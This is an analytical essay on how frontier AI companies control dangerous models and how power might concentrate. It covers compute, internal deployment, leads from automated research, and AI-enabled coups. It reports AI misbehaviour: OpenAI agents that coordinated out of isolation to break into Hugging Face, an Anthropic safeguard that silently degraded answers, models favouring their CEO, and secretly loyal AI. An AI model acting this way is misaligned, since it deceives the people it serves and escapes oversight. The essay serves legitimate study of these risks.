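# Private control of dangerously capable AI and the means of restricting its development

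## Who controls the most capable AI systems, and where development can be stopped

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day. Leading ones in 2026 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Some of their models have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause mass harm or help someone seize power, such as expert-level hacking, weapons design or automated AI research. The companies themselves make most of the decisions about these models, including which to train, which employees may use them, and which customers get them and in what form. Governments, courts and rivals can object to these decisions, but often they must first find out about them.

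That raises the questions of whether unequal access to such systems could let a company, or a few people inside one, override everyone who could normally stop them, and what could limit the development of dangerous systems before that happens. Both depend on how a model is made and who decides at each step.

### From chips to public release

Development starts with computing hardware, which the industry calls "compute", and a few firms supply nearly all of it. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, put Nvidia's share of AI chip sales at 83% by value in early 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They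 rent it, so the owners could in principle refuse them access, and a government could press the owners to do so. Outsiders can observe this stage more easily than any other before release, because data centres are large and use a lot of power. Epoch AI estimates each developer's capacity from power disclosures, financial filings, analysts' figures and its own study of the sites.

Next comes the training run. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist gives a simplified account of it. The developer builds a large computer and uses it to "pretrain" a model, which means making it predict a very large body of data piece by piece. The developer then applies other techniques, such as reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), to draw out abilities that pretraining has already put there. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, the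 run used more than 100,000 processors at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Training runs can take three months or more, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a training run uses. It can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and by the running time. A hypothetical run on 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second continuously for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), would use roughly 8 × 10²⁶ operations. Lawmakers often use training compute as a proxy for capability because developers know roughly how much a run will use before anyone has tested the model. But better training methods reach the same capability with fewer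 operations, so stronger models gradually fall below any fixed threshold.

The size of a training run is also a poor guide to exactly what the resulting model will be able to do. OpenAI tracks perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, where lower is better. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's chief scientist writes that nobody could tell beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values. An executive who approves a run therefore doesn't fully know what the model will be able to do. That executive works for the developer, and outsiders usually hear of the run when the company has something to announce.

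A training run produces a file of numbers, the model weights, which encode what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission. Once the weights exist, it is too late to prevent the model from being created, and control depends on who holds copies. The developer decides where to store the weights and how well to guard them, and outsiders can't see any of this. A rival can also benefit without stealing the weights, by putting large numbers of questions to the model and training its own model on the answers. This practice is called distillation, and Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts at it.

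The developer's own staff usually get the model first. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, whether before a public release or instead of one. Internal versions often run with fewer safeguards and more permissions, which may let them read the company's private code, change experimental code or launch further training runs. Internal use also produces none of the user reports, press coverage or tests by researchers that a public product does. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and Pistillo, 2025) expected companies to use the most advanced systems internally first, and found that this stage was apparently not governed.

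Even the developer of an AI system may not see enough of what it does. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were supposed to take hacking tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later, Fortune (2026) reported.

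The company may next choose a restricted release, in which it gives the model, or its most dangerous functions, only to users it has selected. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI did it in September with Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features, which went to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI declined to tell Fortune which organisations had access. Customers, academics, journalists and competitors cannot all test the product for themselves until its public release.

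### One model in several versions

In some fields, the version they test is weaker than the one the maker holds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical model weights. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic also uses a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards for testing.

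The mechanism is easiest to see in Fable 5, the predecessor from June 2026. Separate AI systems called classifiers watch for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When one triggers, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that with the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on its tests of offensive hacking. These are the company's own results, from tests in which nobody tried to evade the classifiers. Anthropic also disclosed that the British government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a general way around them during brief testing. Because classifiers are separate from the model, a developer can switch them off for a favoured customer, or for itself, without retraining it.

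Whether a model needs such treatment depends on capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous ability that trigger a duty or precaution. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It meets CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 and below CB-2, but said it was somewhat uncertain. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale for hacking ability.

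### Three inequalities of access

Some AI developers have far more computing power than others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts each company's hardware into equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100. Its median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. OpenAI's total is nearly three times SpaceXAI's, but its lead over Google DeepMind is well within the margin of error.

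Gaps of that size have opened and closed before in other industries. This one is more worrying because an intelligence explosion, a term from the mathematician I. J. Good, is possible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes his 1965 argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Chan and colleagues describe this loop in present-day terms. AI systems take over a growing share of AI research, which in effect enlarges the research workforce, and that workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it again. Factors that would slow the loop include diminishing returns, scarce compute and the months a training run takes. If the loop did run fast, a rival only a few months behind might never catch up.

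A second gap separates a developer from everyone else, including governments. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. A White House official said that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On that account, the US government knew because OpenAI chose to tell it. The gap extends to the models themselves. Mills reported in November, from more than two dozen sources, that both Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than any they had released (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would make the gap permanent. An Anthropic spokesperson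 told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Access is also unequal within a developer. Most employees use an internal system as it is, but Kwon and Casper point out that some can rewrite its standing instructions, adjust its behavioural guidelines or connect it to other tools. In their example, an employee with the right permissions redirects the system towards harmful goals, either deliberately or through a badly written instruction. This example is hypothetical, unlike the OpenAI and Epoch AI examples, and it would be hard to tell from outside whether it had happened. The danger grows as AI systems replace staff, because people with those permissions then need the cooperation of fewer colleagues.

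### What counts as override

To override someone, as the term is used here, is to get one's way against rivals, courts, voters or a government that could normally prevent it. Stead and Hobbs adapt the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, "including over the resistance of others". Overcoming resistance proves little by itself, since any firm that takes a customer from a competitor does so. The test is whether those who could normally stop an actor can still do so effectively.

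Market dominance passes that test. Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, but a court could break it up, a legislature could tax it, and its customers could pay someone else to design chips for them. Lobbying also passes, even when it succeeds, because officials can refuse what a company asks for and voters can remove officials who agree to it. Override begins when a company can go ahead despite a refusal.

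Either can gradually become override. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, distinguishes outright power grabs, economic forces that could make a company rich enough to bypass institutions, and interference with people's ability to understand what is going on. It expects the three to reinforce one another. Chan and colleagues add that existing checks work only while no actor can vastly out-think the rest. If a company's systems could persuade any official to do anything, using them that way would still formally count as lobbying.

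A small real case comes close to override. Anthropic's first system card for Fable 5 described safeguards against helping customers build their own frontier models. The card stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user", as quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic would alter the request or steer the model to make its help less effective, without telling the customer at the time. Customers reacted angrily, and within 48 hours Anthropic had switched to a visible handover to a weaker model, a change it also recorded in the revised card. The original safeguard resembled override because customers who don't know that an answer is worse than it could be can't complain about it or take their work elsewhere. It fell short of override because customers could still say no. Anthropic had announced the practice, it covered a narrow set of requests,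 and the people affected quickly got it reversed. Whether it was override would be much less clear if Anthropic had left the safeguard out of its system card.

### Where restriction can act, and who can impose it

Restrictions can apply to chips, training, model weights, internal use or release. A company can impose them on itself or its customers, a state can impose them by law, and several states can agree on them. The table gives an example of each combination. Some are existing practice, and others are only proposals or possibilities.

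| Point | Company | State | Agreement between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A cloud provider declines to rent to a developer | Export controls; licences for large data centres | Limits on chip stocks, with inspection |
| Training | A developer pauses or delays a run | A compute cap, that is, a legal ceiling on training compute | A common cap |
| Weights | Security against theft; a decision not to publish | Security standards; limits on publication | Joint custody |
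| Internal use | Approval before staff may use a model; monitoring of agents | Mandatory reports; inspectors on site | Exchange of incident reports; mutual inspection |
| Release | Restricted release; classifiers | Testing before sale; power to order a withdrawal | Shared release standards |

Chips are the earliest and most visible point at which to restrict AI development, but a limit on hardware would also affect many people who are not training frontier models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the leading developers together probably used under half. Product regulators are most familiar with acting at release, but that is too late to affect what a model does inside the company before then.

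Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that the ability to build AI systems, the ability to check them and the authority to stop them belong to different parties. Companies build the systems and make the decisions, independent evaluators can examine the systems and warn about them but cannot stop their development, and governments can regulate only within their borders. A company can slow its own development but not that of other companies, and the same is true of countries. An agreement between states could bind all its signatories, provided that each can verify that the others are complying. Verifying limits on chips means finding and inspecting large buildings. To verify limits on companies' internal use of AI, inspectors would need to know what a company's employees and AI agents have permission to do on a given day.

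## A company with a growing lead over its rivals and its government

A company has exclusive access when it keeps for its own staff a system more capable than anyone else has. At the pace of AI progress in 2026, this advantage lasts a few months and is mostly commercial. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that it could matter far more once AI systems do most AI research, and that the leading company might then become strong enough to threaten the American government.

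### From a few months' lead to a private power

Cotra describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable and says that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has been more than a few months ahead of the other two in recent years. While that holds, a government that distrusts one supplier can turn to another, and competitors will soon match whatever one company's model can do.

If automation made AI research ten times faster than it is now, three months would bring the progress that currently takes two and a half years. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company with a few months' lead at "AI research parity", roughly the point at which AI does AI research as well as people do, would quickly build AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's. She says this depends heavily on "takeoff speed", or how fast AI goes from that point to abilities far beyond it.

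Cotra also argues that people increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already rely on it to find and repair flaws as fast as other AI systems discover them. She expects auditors to need it against subtle fraud, and police forces to need it against drones that can hunt down anyone. As long as several companies sell comparable systems, a customer can use one company's AI to guard against another's. If one company gained a runaway lead, no other system would be good enough, and she writes that we might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude".

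The company could then use its position in one of two ways. It could train its AI to follow the company or its chief executive instead of the chain of command, then sell it to the army and the police, who would depend on it completely. Or it could sell nothing and use a huge internal workforce of superintelligent AI (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work) to develop weapons that would threaten the US military. The second route worries outsiders because there would be no sale at which anyone could inspect the AI.

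In this argument the AI systems do exactly what the company wants. Cotra treats AI systems that turn on people as a separate danger. A company could also reach this position without planning to. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was deeply uneasy about how quickly, and partly by chance, power had gathered in a few AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned in September about one person or company using a very powerful AI to "impress their worldview onto everyone else", according to The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*. Both men sell the product they describe as powerful, so their concern is weak evidence that the scenario is possible.

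Almost all of the argument depends on the claim that automated research widens the company's lead over its rivals and its government. Without a large lead, the point about defence only supports buying security software from more than one firm.

### What a three-month lead turns into

Suppose one company is three months ahead of another when its AI reaches research parity, and its research then runs *k* times faster. The follower, still working at the present pace, needs three months to reach the same point. In that time the leader makes 3*k* "ordinary months" of progress, meaning what a company would achieve in 3*k* months at the present pace. Its lead is then 3*k* ordinary months, which is 6 if *k* = 2 and 30 if *k* = 10.

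The larger number, thirty months, is the time between March 2024, when GPT-4 was still OpenAI's leading model, and the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

When the follower reaches parity, its research speeds up too, and if both companies then run at the same *k*, the gap in progress stops growing. The follower stays three months behind on the calendar throughout, so the gap in progress at any moment is three months multiplied by the leader's average speed over the latest three months. The lead is therefore large only while research is running fast, and a company that meant to exploit it would have about three months to use its tools before the follower had the same ones. Cotra's argument implicitly assumes that the leader can do something in that time that the follower can't undo. Building weapons that threaten a state might meet this condition, but gaining a larger share of the chatbot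 market wouldn't.

The sum so far assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice people change jobs, results get out, thieves copy files, and rivals distil better models. Suppose that the follower picks up a share *s* of the leader's extra progress as it happens. The follower then moves at 1 + *s*(*k* − 1) ordinary months per month, reaches parity sooner, and at that moment the gap is

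gap = 3*k* / (1 + *s*(*k* − 1)).

| Speed-up of the leader's research (*k*) | Nothing leaks | A tenth leaks | Half leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 5.5 months | 4 months |
| 5 | 15 months | 10.7 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 30 months | 15.8 months | 5.5 months |

Leaks barely affect the gap when the speed-up is small, but they limit it when the speed-up is large. As *k* grows without limit, the gap approaches 3/*s* months, so it can never exceed 30 months if a tenth of the extra progress leaks, or six months if half does. But *s* probably won't stay constant. A company that replaces researchers with AI agents has fewer people who could take its ideas to a competitor, and a company that doesn't sell its best model gives outsiders no chance to train on its answers. Both changes lower *s* at about the time *k* would be rising.

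Chips limit how much AI can speed up research, because researchers have to test their ideas on computers and wait for the results. Training runs are the clearest example. If half of all research time is spent waiting and AI does the other half ten times faster, research speeds up only 1.8 times, and even infinitely fast thinking would only double its speed. If waiting takes up a tenth of the time, the same AI makes research a little over five times faster. AI might design experiments that need fewer chips, though, and a leader with a much better product could use the income to rent hardware that would otherwise have gone to a rival. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had roughly equal computing power at the end of 2025, so neither could simply have outbid the other.

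Discoveries may also get harder. Suppose the leader's research runs at ten times the ordinary pace in the first quarter after parity, five times in the second and twice in the third. The follower goes through the same sequence a quarter later, so the gap shrinks from 30 months of ordinary progress to 15 and then to 6. 80,000 Hours writes that an intelligence explosion might fizzle quickly and let laggards catch up. It expects a lasting advantage for one company only if competitors start far enough behind or the leader's first jump is big enough. If each discovery instead makes the next one easier, *k* and the gap both keep rising, even though the follower is never more than three months behind on the calendar.

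### How fast research was going in 2026

Anthropic publishes the most direct evidence about its own *k*. Its R&D Automation Index estimates what share of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads", with people supervising. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution, and the index doesn't measure how fast the work gets done. Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. If *k* is below 2, a three-month lead grows to less than six months.

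These two findings are more compatible than they seem. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would run only 1.35 times faster. This is a rough estimate, because Claude also speeds up work that people lead. The same calculation gives a speed-up of 2 times at 50%, 4 times at 75% and 10 times at 90%. Under these assumptions, the speed-up stays modest until AI does nearly all of the work and then rises steeply. The absence of a twofold acceleration in 2026 is therefore to be expected whether a much larger one is coming or the index levels off at 40%. The evidence is against the view that a runaway lead had already begun, but it is a poor guide to 2027.

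People disagree about whether the remaining work will be as easy to automate. Ramez Naam, in a September 2026 article whose title asks where the intelligence explosion is, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. This could be consistent with Anthropic's index if Claude leads the simpler part of the work and the rest needs judgement about which questions are worth asking, an ability that has improved more slowly. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that forthcoming models could automate AI research, but this was a prediction and he offered no measurement to support it.

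AI can also improve quickly for reasons other than AI doing the research. James Tillman, in a November 2026 essay for Forethought, a research group that studies very rapid AI progress, thinks that the recent speed-up in general capabilities is probably due to "test-time scaling", which means spending more computation on each task when a model is in use, for instance by letting it reason for longer or running many copies. Early reasoning models stopped benefiting at about the amount of computation per task that their developers had used in training. A model trained to reason for up to 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) gained nothing from using a million. Tillman believes that within the last year or so developers have begun to build models that keep improving well past that limit, perhaps only in some fields. He calls this compute extrapolation.

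With compute extrapolation, a company's lead depends on its computing power as well as its model weights. Two groups with the same weights can have very unequal systems if one can use a thousand times more computation per task. Tillman gives the example of a company that uses 10²⁴ operations on a single important problem, such as finding more efficient training methods. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need just under three hours for that. Without compute extrapolation, the company would first have had to train its model on many problems of that size, which would be enormously expensive. With it, the company can concentrate computation on the few questions that would speed up its research most, and perhaps start the feedback loop before it has trained a better model.

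There is less doubt that the leading companies are close, at least in the products they sell. On an index run by the firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were level at 53 points in early September 2026. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. A lead that opens in three weeks can presumably close about as quickly. But such indexes cover only models that outsiders can test, and according to Mills, both Anthropic and OpenAI held far more powerful ones that they had not released. Cotra's argument is about the systems that companies don't release, and nobody outside can measure how far apart those are.

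### What a government could still do

Cotra concludes that if a company gets thirty months ahead, ordinary institutions and all other AI might be woefully inadequate against it. This is easy to believe in computer security, where an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders' weaker tools have missed, but it is less clear in other areas.

Governments could make up part of the gap by using more computing power. If models keep improving with more computation, a state that takes over data centres can run the second-best model on a scale that the leader can't match. OpenAI used only about a tenth, or slightly more, of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. How much this would help depends on how far a model can usefully go beyond its training, which Tillman expects to vary by field. Going beyond its training should be easiest where a system can check its own progress, as in mathematics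 or hacking.

Armies could also refuse to depend on one supplier. Another Forethought article, on militaries run largely by AI, recommends that they use different models from different vendors, each with its own channel for updates, so that one hidden flaw can't compromise the whole force at once. The advice is sound while the vendors are comparable, but once one of them is far ahead, every drone running a competitor's software is weaker, and a general who fears a foreign enemy will be tempted to standardise on the best. The same article describes how competition between states forces armies to automate despite their reluctance, and that pressure would also work against using several vendors.

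A state can also act without using AI, by cutting off a data centre's electricity, seizing the building and arresting the people who run it. These powers work only if officials understand what is happening in time. Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher quoted by Qureshi, doubts that checks and balances which evolved over centuries at human speed will work at AI speed. In August 2026 the White House knew about OpenAI's worries over Astra because OpenAI had volunteered them, which a company planning to defy the government would not do.

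But building weapons takes factories, which are hard to hide. Jordan Stone's October 2026 study, also for Forethought, is about access to space, but it is a rare attempt to estimate the cost of making a lead permanent. It considers a first mover that shoots down rivals' rockets as they launch. The interceptors would cost roughly $150 billion to $390 billion, which the United States could afford, but rivals could respond with mass launches, anti-satellite weapons or threats of war on Earth. Stone estimates about an 85% chance that an early start in space produces a big lead from which others can recover, and about a 5% chance that it produces complete domination. If even a state with a physical chokepoint usually ends up with a recoverable lead, a company that has to order its hardware from other firms should find it even harder to make its lead permanent.

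Hacking and persuasion need no factories, so a company with only a few months to act is more likely to use them. 80,000 Hours mentions both persuading others to cede power and building a secret military force, and concedes that this is closer to science fiction than an ordinary coup is.

The British East India Company is a precedent for a company with the powers of a state. Mukunda, in *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bloomberg column republished in Bulgarian, recalls that it minted coins, ran courts, collected taxes and commanded about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. The soldiers swore their oath to the company. Britain nationalised it only after the Indian rebellion of 1857, more than ninety years after it won the right to tax Bengal. In the 1770s nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons held its shares or took its money.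 The British government had the means to stop the company throughout this period, but for most of it the government's members had reasons not to.

### Putting a number on it

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) for Forethought's newsletter, gives the most explicit estimate. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone has solved the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

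Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because, according to nonplus, officials in the company's own government can notice its growing power and step in. Linch, a reader who commented on Cotra's essay, similarly thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch would then decide what values frontier AI gets and which models are released, which he also found fairly concerning.

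These numbers rest almost entirely on judgement. nonplus describes them as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model, which takes more detailed gut estimates as input. Splitting a guess into parts can expose a bad assumption, but it doesn't add evidence, and small changes in the parts can greatly change the result. For example, if a route has four steps that must all succeed (an illustration, not the model in the post), a 53% chance at each step gives about 8% overall, while 65% gives 18% and 40% gives under 3%. Hardly anyone could justify choosing 53% over 65% for an event with no precedent. nonplus also calls the post's ranges wide.

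The 8% also measures something different from what Cotra asked about. A company could defy its government on something important, such as an order to stop a training run, and that would count as override even if a handful of people never controlled the future. The 8% is also conditional on the two assumptions, so someone who gives them an even chance of both holding should count only 4 percentage points from these routes. The second-largest danger on the list is an elected leader in partnership with a company, so AI companies matter to more of the 23% than the 8% suggests.

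The estimate does show where the disagreement lies. nonplus assumes the government can see the company's power growing, whereas in Cotra's scenario the company keeps its best systems to itself and finishes within months. nonplus's reasoning would be hard to dispute if officials had reliable, current knowledge of what each developer runs internally, but without that knowledge the 8% looks optimistic.

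### Selling whatever the company uses itself

Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same level to stop any one of them from getting far ahead, but she sets the idea aside because it is difficult to engineer precisely and a tighter race leaves each company less slack to make its systems safe. She is more interested in two legal requirements.

The first would require an AI company to offer every model it uses internally for sale to anyone. This sets *s* in the arithmetic above to 1. If the follower can buy the leader's automated researcher on the day the leader starts using it, both speed up together and a three-month lead stays at three months. Governments could buy the same system to defend themselves, and journalists and academics could examine it. The company would no longer have a secret generation of models behind the public one.

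The objection to Cotra's rule is that some of these models are dangerous. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reserves for vetted customers, is above the company's CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Under the rule, Anthropic would have to sell Mythos to everyone or stop its own staff from using it. Anthropic might reply that it already sells the same weights to the public as Fable, behind classifiers. But if that counts as compliance, the gap would remain in hacking and biology, the fields where a company could most easily threaten a government.

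*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) takes this objection further. Everyone else's AI must be strong enough to balance the leader's but, to be safe in everyone's hands, too weak to improve itself without limit or to design superweapons. The essay says such a level probably doesn't exist, because AI is "more like a gun that can turn into a nuke". It concludes that the fewer people control such AI at first, the better, which amounts to accepting the outcome that Cotra wants to prevent and hoping for decent rulers. It also grants that spreading weaker AI widely in the near term might well help. The problem is then one of timing, because sharing would be fairly safe while the leaders are close and nobody needs the rule, but would become dangerous at about the point where one of them pulls ahead.

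*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) notes that some dangers call for tighter control of frontier models while others, including the concentration of power, call for wider distribution, so a remedy for one can make another worse. According to the paper, neither extreme is likely to end well.

The rule has practical gaps too. It would give customers equal access to a model but not to computing power. If Tillman is right about compute extrapolation, a developer that spends 10²⁴ operations on a problem gets a far better answer than a customer who can afford only a millionth of that. A seller could also set an absurd price or forbid the uses that matter. Anthropic's first version of Fable 5 quietly gave worse help to customers building their own frontier models, and a rule that allowed this would leave the follower no better off. Lawmakers would have to regulate prices and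 terms of service as well as the sale itself, and decide whether a company "uses" a half-trained model that three researchers are testing.

The rule might be more valuable for slowing a company's feedback loop than for the sales it produces. A company that judged a model too dangerous to sell could not use it for research either, so it would have to make the model safe enough for the public first or do without it. The rule would then act as a conditional pause, triggered by the developer's own assessment of danger. That would give developers a strong reason to assess their models as harmless. They would also be under pressure from rivals in countries without the rule.

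### Training models to obey the law

Cotra's second requirement is that companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it difficult for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do otherwise. If this approach worked, the AI workforce would refuse to build an illegal arsenal no matter who asked, which would directly block the company's weapons programme. The approach also wouldn't spread dangerous abilities to anyone.

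Much of what a company could do with a huge lead is legal, however. Most countries' laws don't forbid a firm to out-compete every other firm, buy up the chip supply, or lobby with arguments that no official can answer. Laws also differ between countries, take years to change and leave much to interpretation, and somebody has to tell the model which interpretation to follow. If the head of government decides, requiring the model to obey the law leads towards the route that worries nonplus most among democracies. A president who can rewrite regulations, or whose lawyers can declare an order lawful, would have an AI workforce that obeyed those orders.

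Developers may not be able to make their models obey the law. A rule requiring this assumes that training reliably produces the intended behaviour, but in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not trained them to do. Developers also keep versions without the usual restraints, such as the "helpful-only" model Anthropic uses for testing, and a chief executive who wanted an obedient workforce might only need to run such a version. The controls would therefore have to cover every copy of the weights and everyone able to retrain them.

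Cotra acknowledges that both requirements need a third party to verify compliance. For the sales rule, an inspector would have to compare the list of models on offer with the models running in the company's data centres. For the law-abiding rule, the inspector would have to monitor training, since a model can behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. Compute extrapolation makes even the tests less reliable, because an evaluator with a modest budget can't rule out abilities that appear only when the developer spends thousands of times more per task.

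Another reader of the essay, Nate Sharpe, asked whether AI could be prevented from reaching research parity. That would leave no lead to multiply, and nobody would have to choose between sharing dangerous models and hoarding them. But it would require every developer within reach of parity to hold back at the same time, because one that didn't would get the whole lead to itself.

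## An AI workforce loyal to a few people

Cotra's company becomes dangerous by pulling far ahead of everyone else. A small group might also seize power while several companies have comparable systems, if AI could do the work that plotters have always needed other people to do. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, calls this an AI-enabled coup. It notes that even dictators never hold power entirely alone. They need soldiers to carry out their orders, civil servants to run the government, and a large workforce to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse.

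### What plotters have needed until now

The need for cooperation is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, since more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. In episode *46* of the podcast AXRP (2025), an interview about the report, Davidson explains this with an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight their own colleagues, so in a crisis most of them side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and a few important buildings, announce that the generals support them, and wait to see whether anyone contradicts them. A tenth of an army can succeed this way even if most other soldiers prefer the old government, because none of them knows that the rest feel the same.

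The same expectations protect established democracies, where soldiers assume that their colleagues will uphold the constitution. The more likely danger there is an executive coup, in which a head of government gradually strips the courts and the legislature of their power to block the leader's decisions. Davidson's clearest example is Venezuela. An executive coup also takes many helpers, who usually want a justification they can believe in. Rulers still need people's cooperation after they take power. Davidson cites military rulers in Ghana who handed back power because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with them.

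AI labour could remove the need for human help both during a coup and afterwards. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a developer might be able to run between one and ten billion copies of a system as capable as a person, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. It counts these copies as five to fifty billion workers because software can work around the clock. The assumption about computation is very uncertain, and replacing soldiers would also take much better robots than exist today. But a small group trying to seize or keep power wouldn't need billions of AI workers, only enough to do the jobs of the people who might refuse.

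Davidson told 80,000 Hours that AI could also let a country compete with others without a healthy and empowered population. Rulers would then lose a selfish reason to treat their citizens well, and Ghana's route back to civilian government would be much harder.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought uses the term "singular loyalty" for AI systems that openly obey one person or a small group. A leader can want such systems without planning a coup, because obedient staff are convenient. A chief executive or president can usually give respectable reasons for wanting them, such as speed or the chain of command.

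AI models may favour their boss without anyone asking them to. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, told eight models from eight developers to be objective and asked them whether a fictional company should cut its investment. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. Models that reported to the chief executive recommended deeper cuts, by 8.1 percentage points of the budget, when the company was about to miss the target than when it was about to clear it. For models that reported to an outside auditor, the difference was 4.3 points. The 3.8-point gap between the two groups falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the effect is significant when the comparison also includes models that reported to the board. The effect is small, three of the eight models showed no significant effect, and most of the models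 dated from 2025 or earlier.

An AI system has a secret loyalty if its makers have given it a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls this person or group the "principal". The principal could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. The system would work normally for its users until the principal's interests were at stake.

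The nearest example in a released product is xAI's Grok 4, which was found in July 2025 to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. The explanation is plausible, but it is hard for outsiders to check, because the model's answers would look much the same if someone had done it on purpose.

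Forethought's third risk factor is exclusive access, which the previous section discussed as a gap between companies but which can also arise within one company. Many employees now use the best models because they need them for research. If AI takes over the research, employees will no longer need the models for it, and access may shrink to a few executives who can demand versions without safeguards. These executives could also conceal how capable the systems are.

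Each of these advantages helps a plotter get the others. A chief executive whose AI engineers obey only him can tell them to build hidden loyalties into the next model, and a president with the best AI strategic adviser can ask it how to persuade the army to buy obedient robots.

### From a company's engineers to the army

In Forethought's company scenario, a company makes an ordinary business decision to build an AI system to replace its senior engineers, and trains it to follow any lawful instruction. Some employees ask for broader ethical limits, but managers refuse because the limits would slow the work down. As the system improves, the company needs fewer engineers, and the chief executive gives more of his instructions directly to AI.

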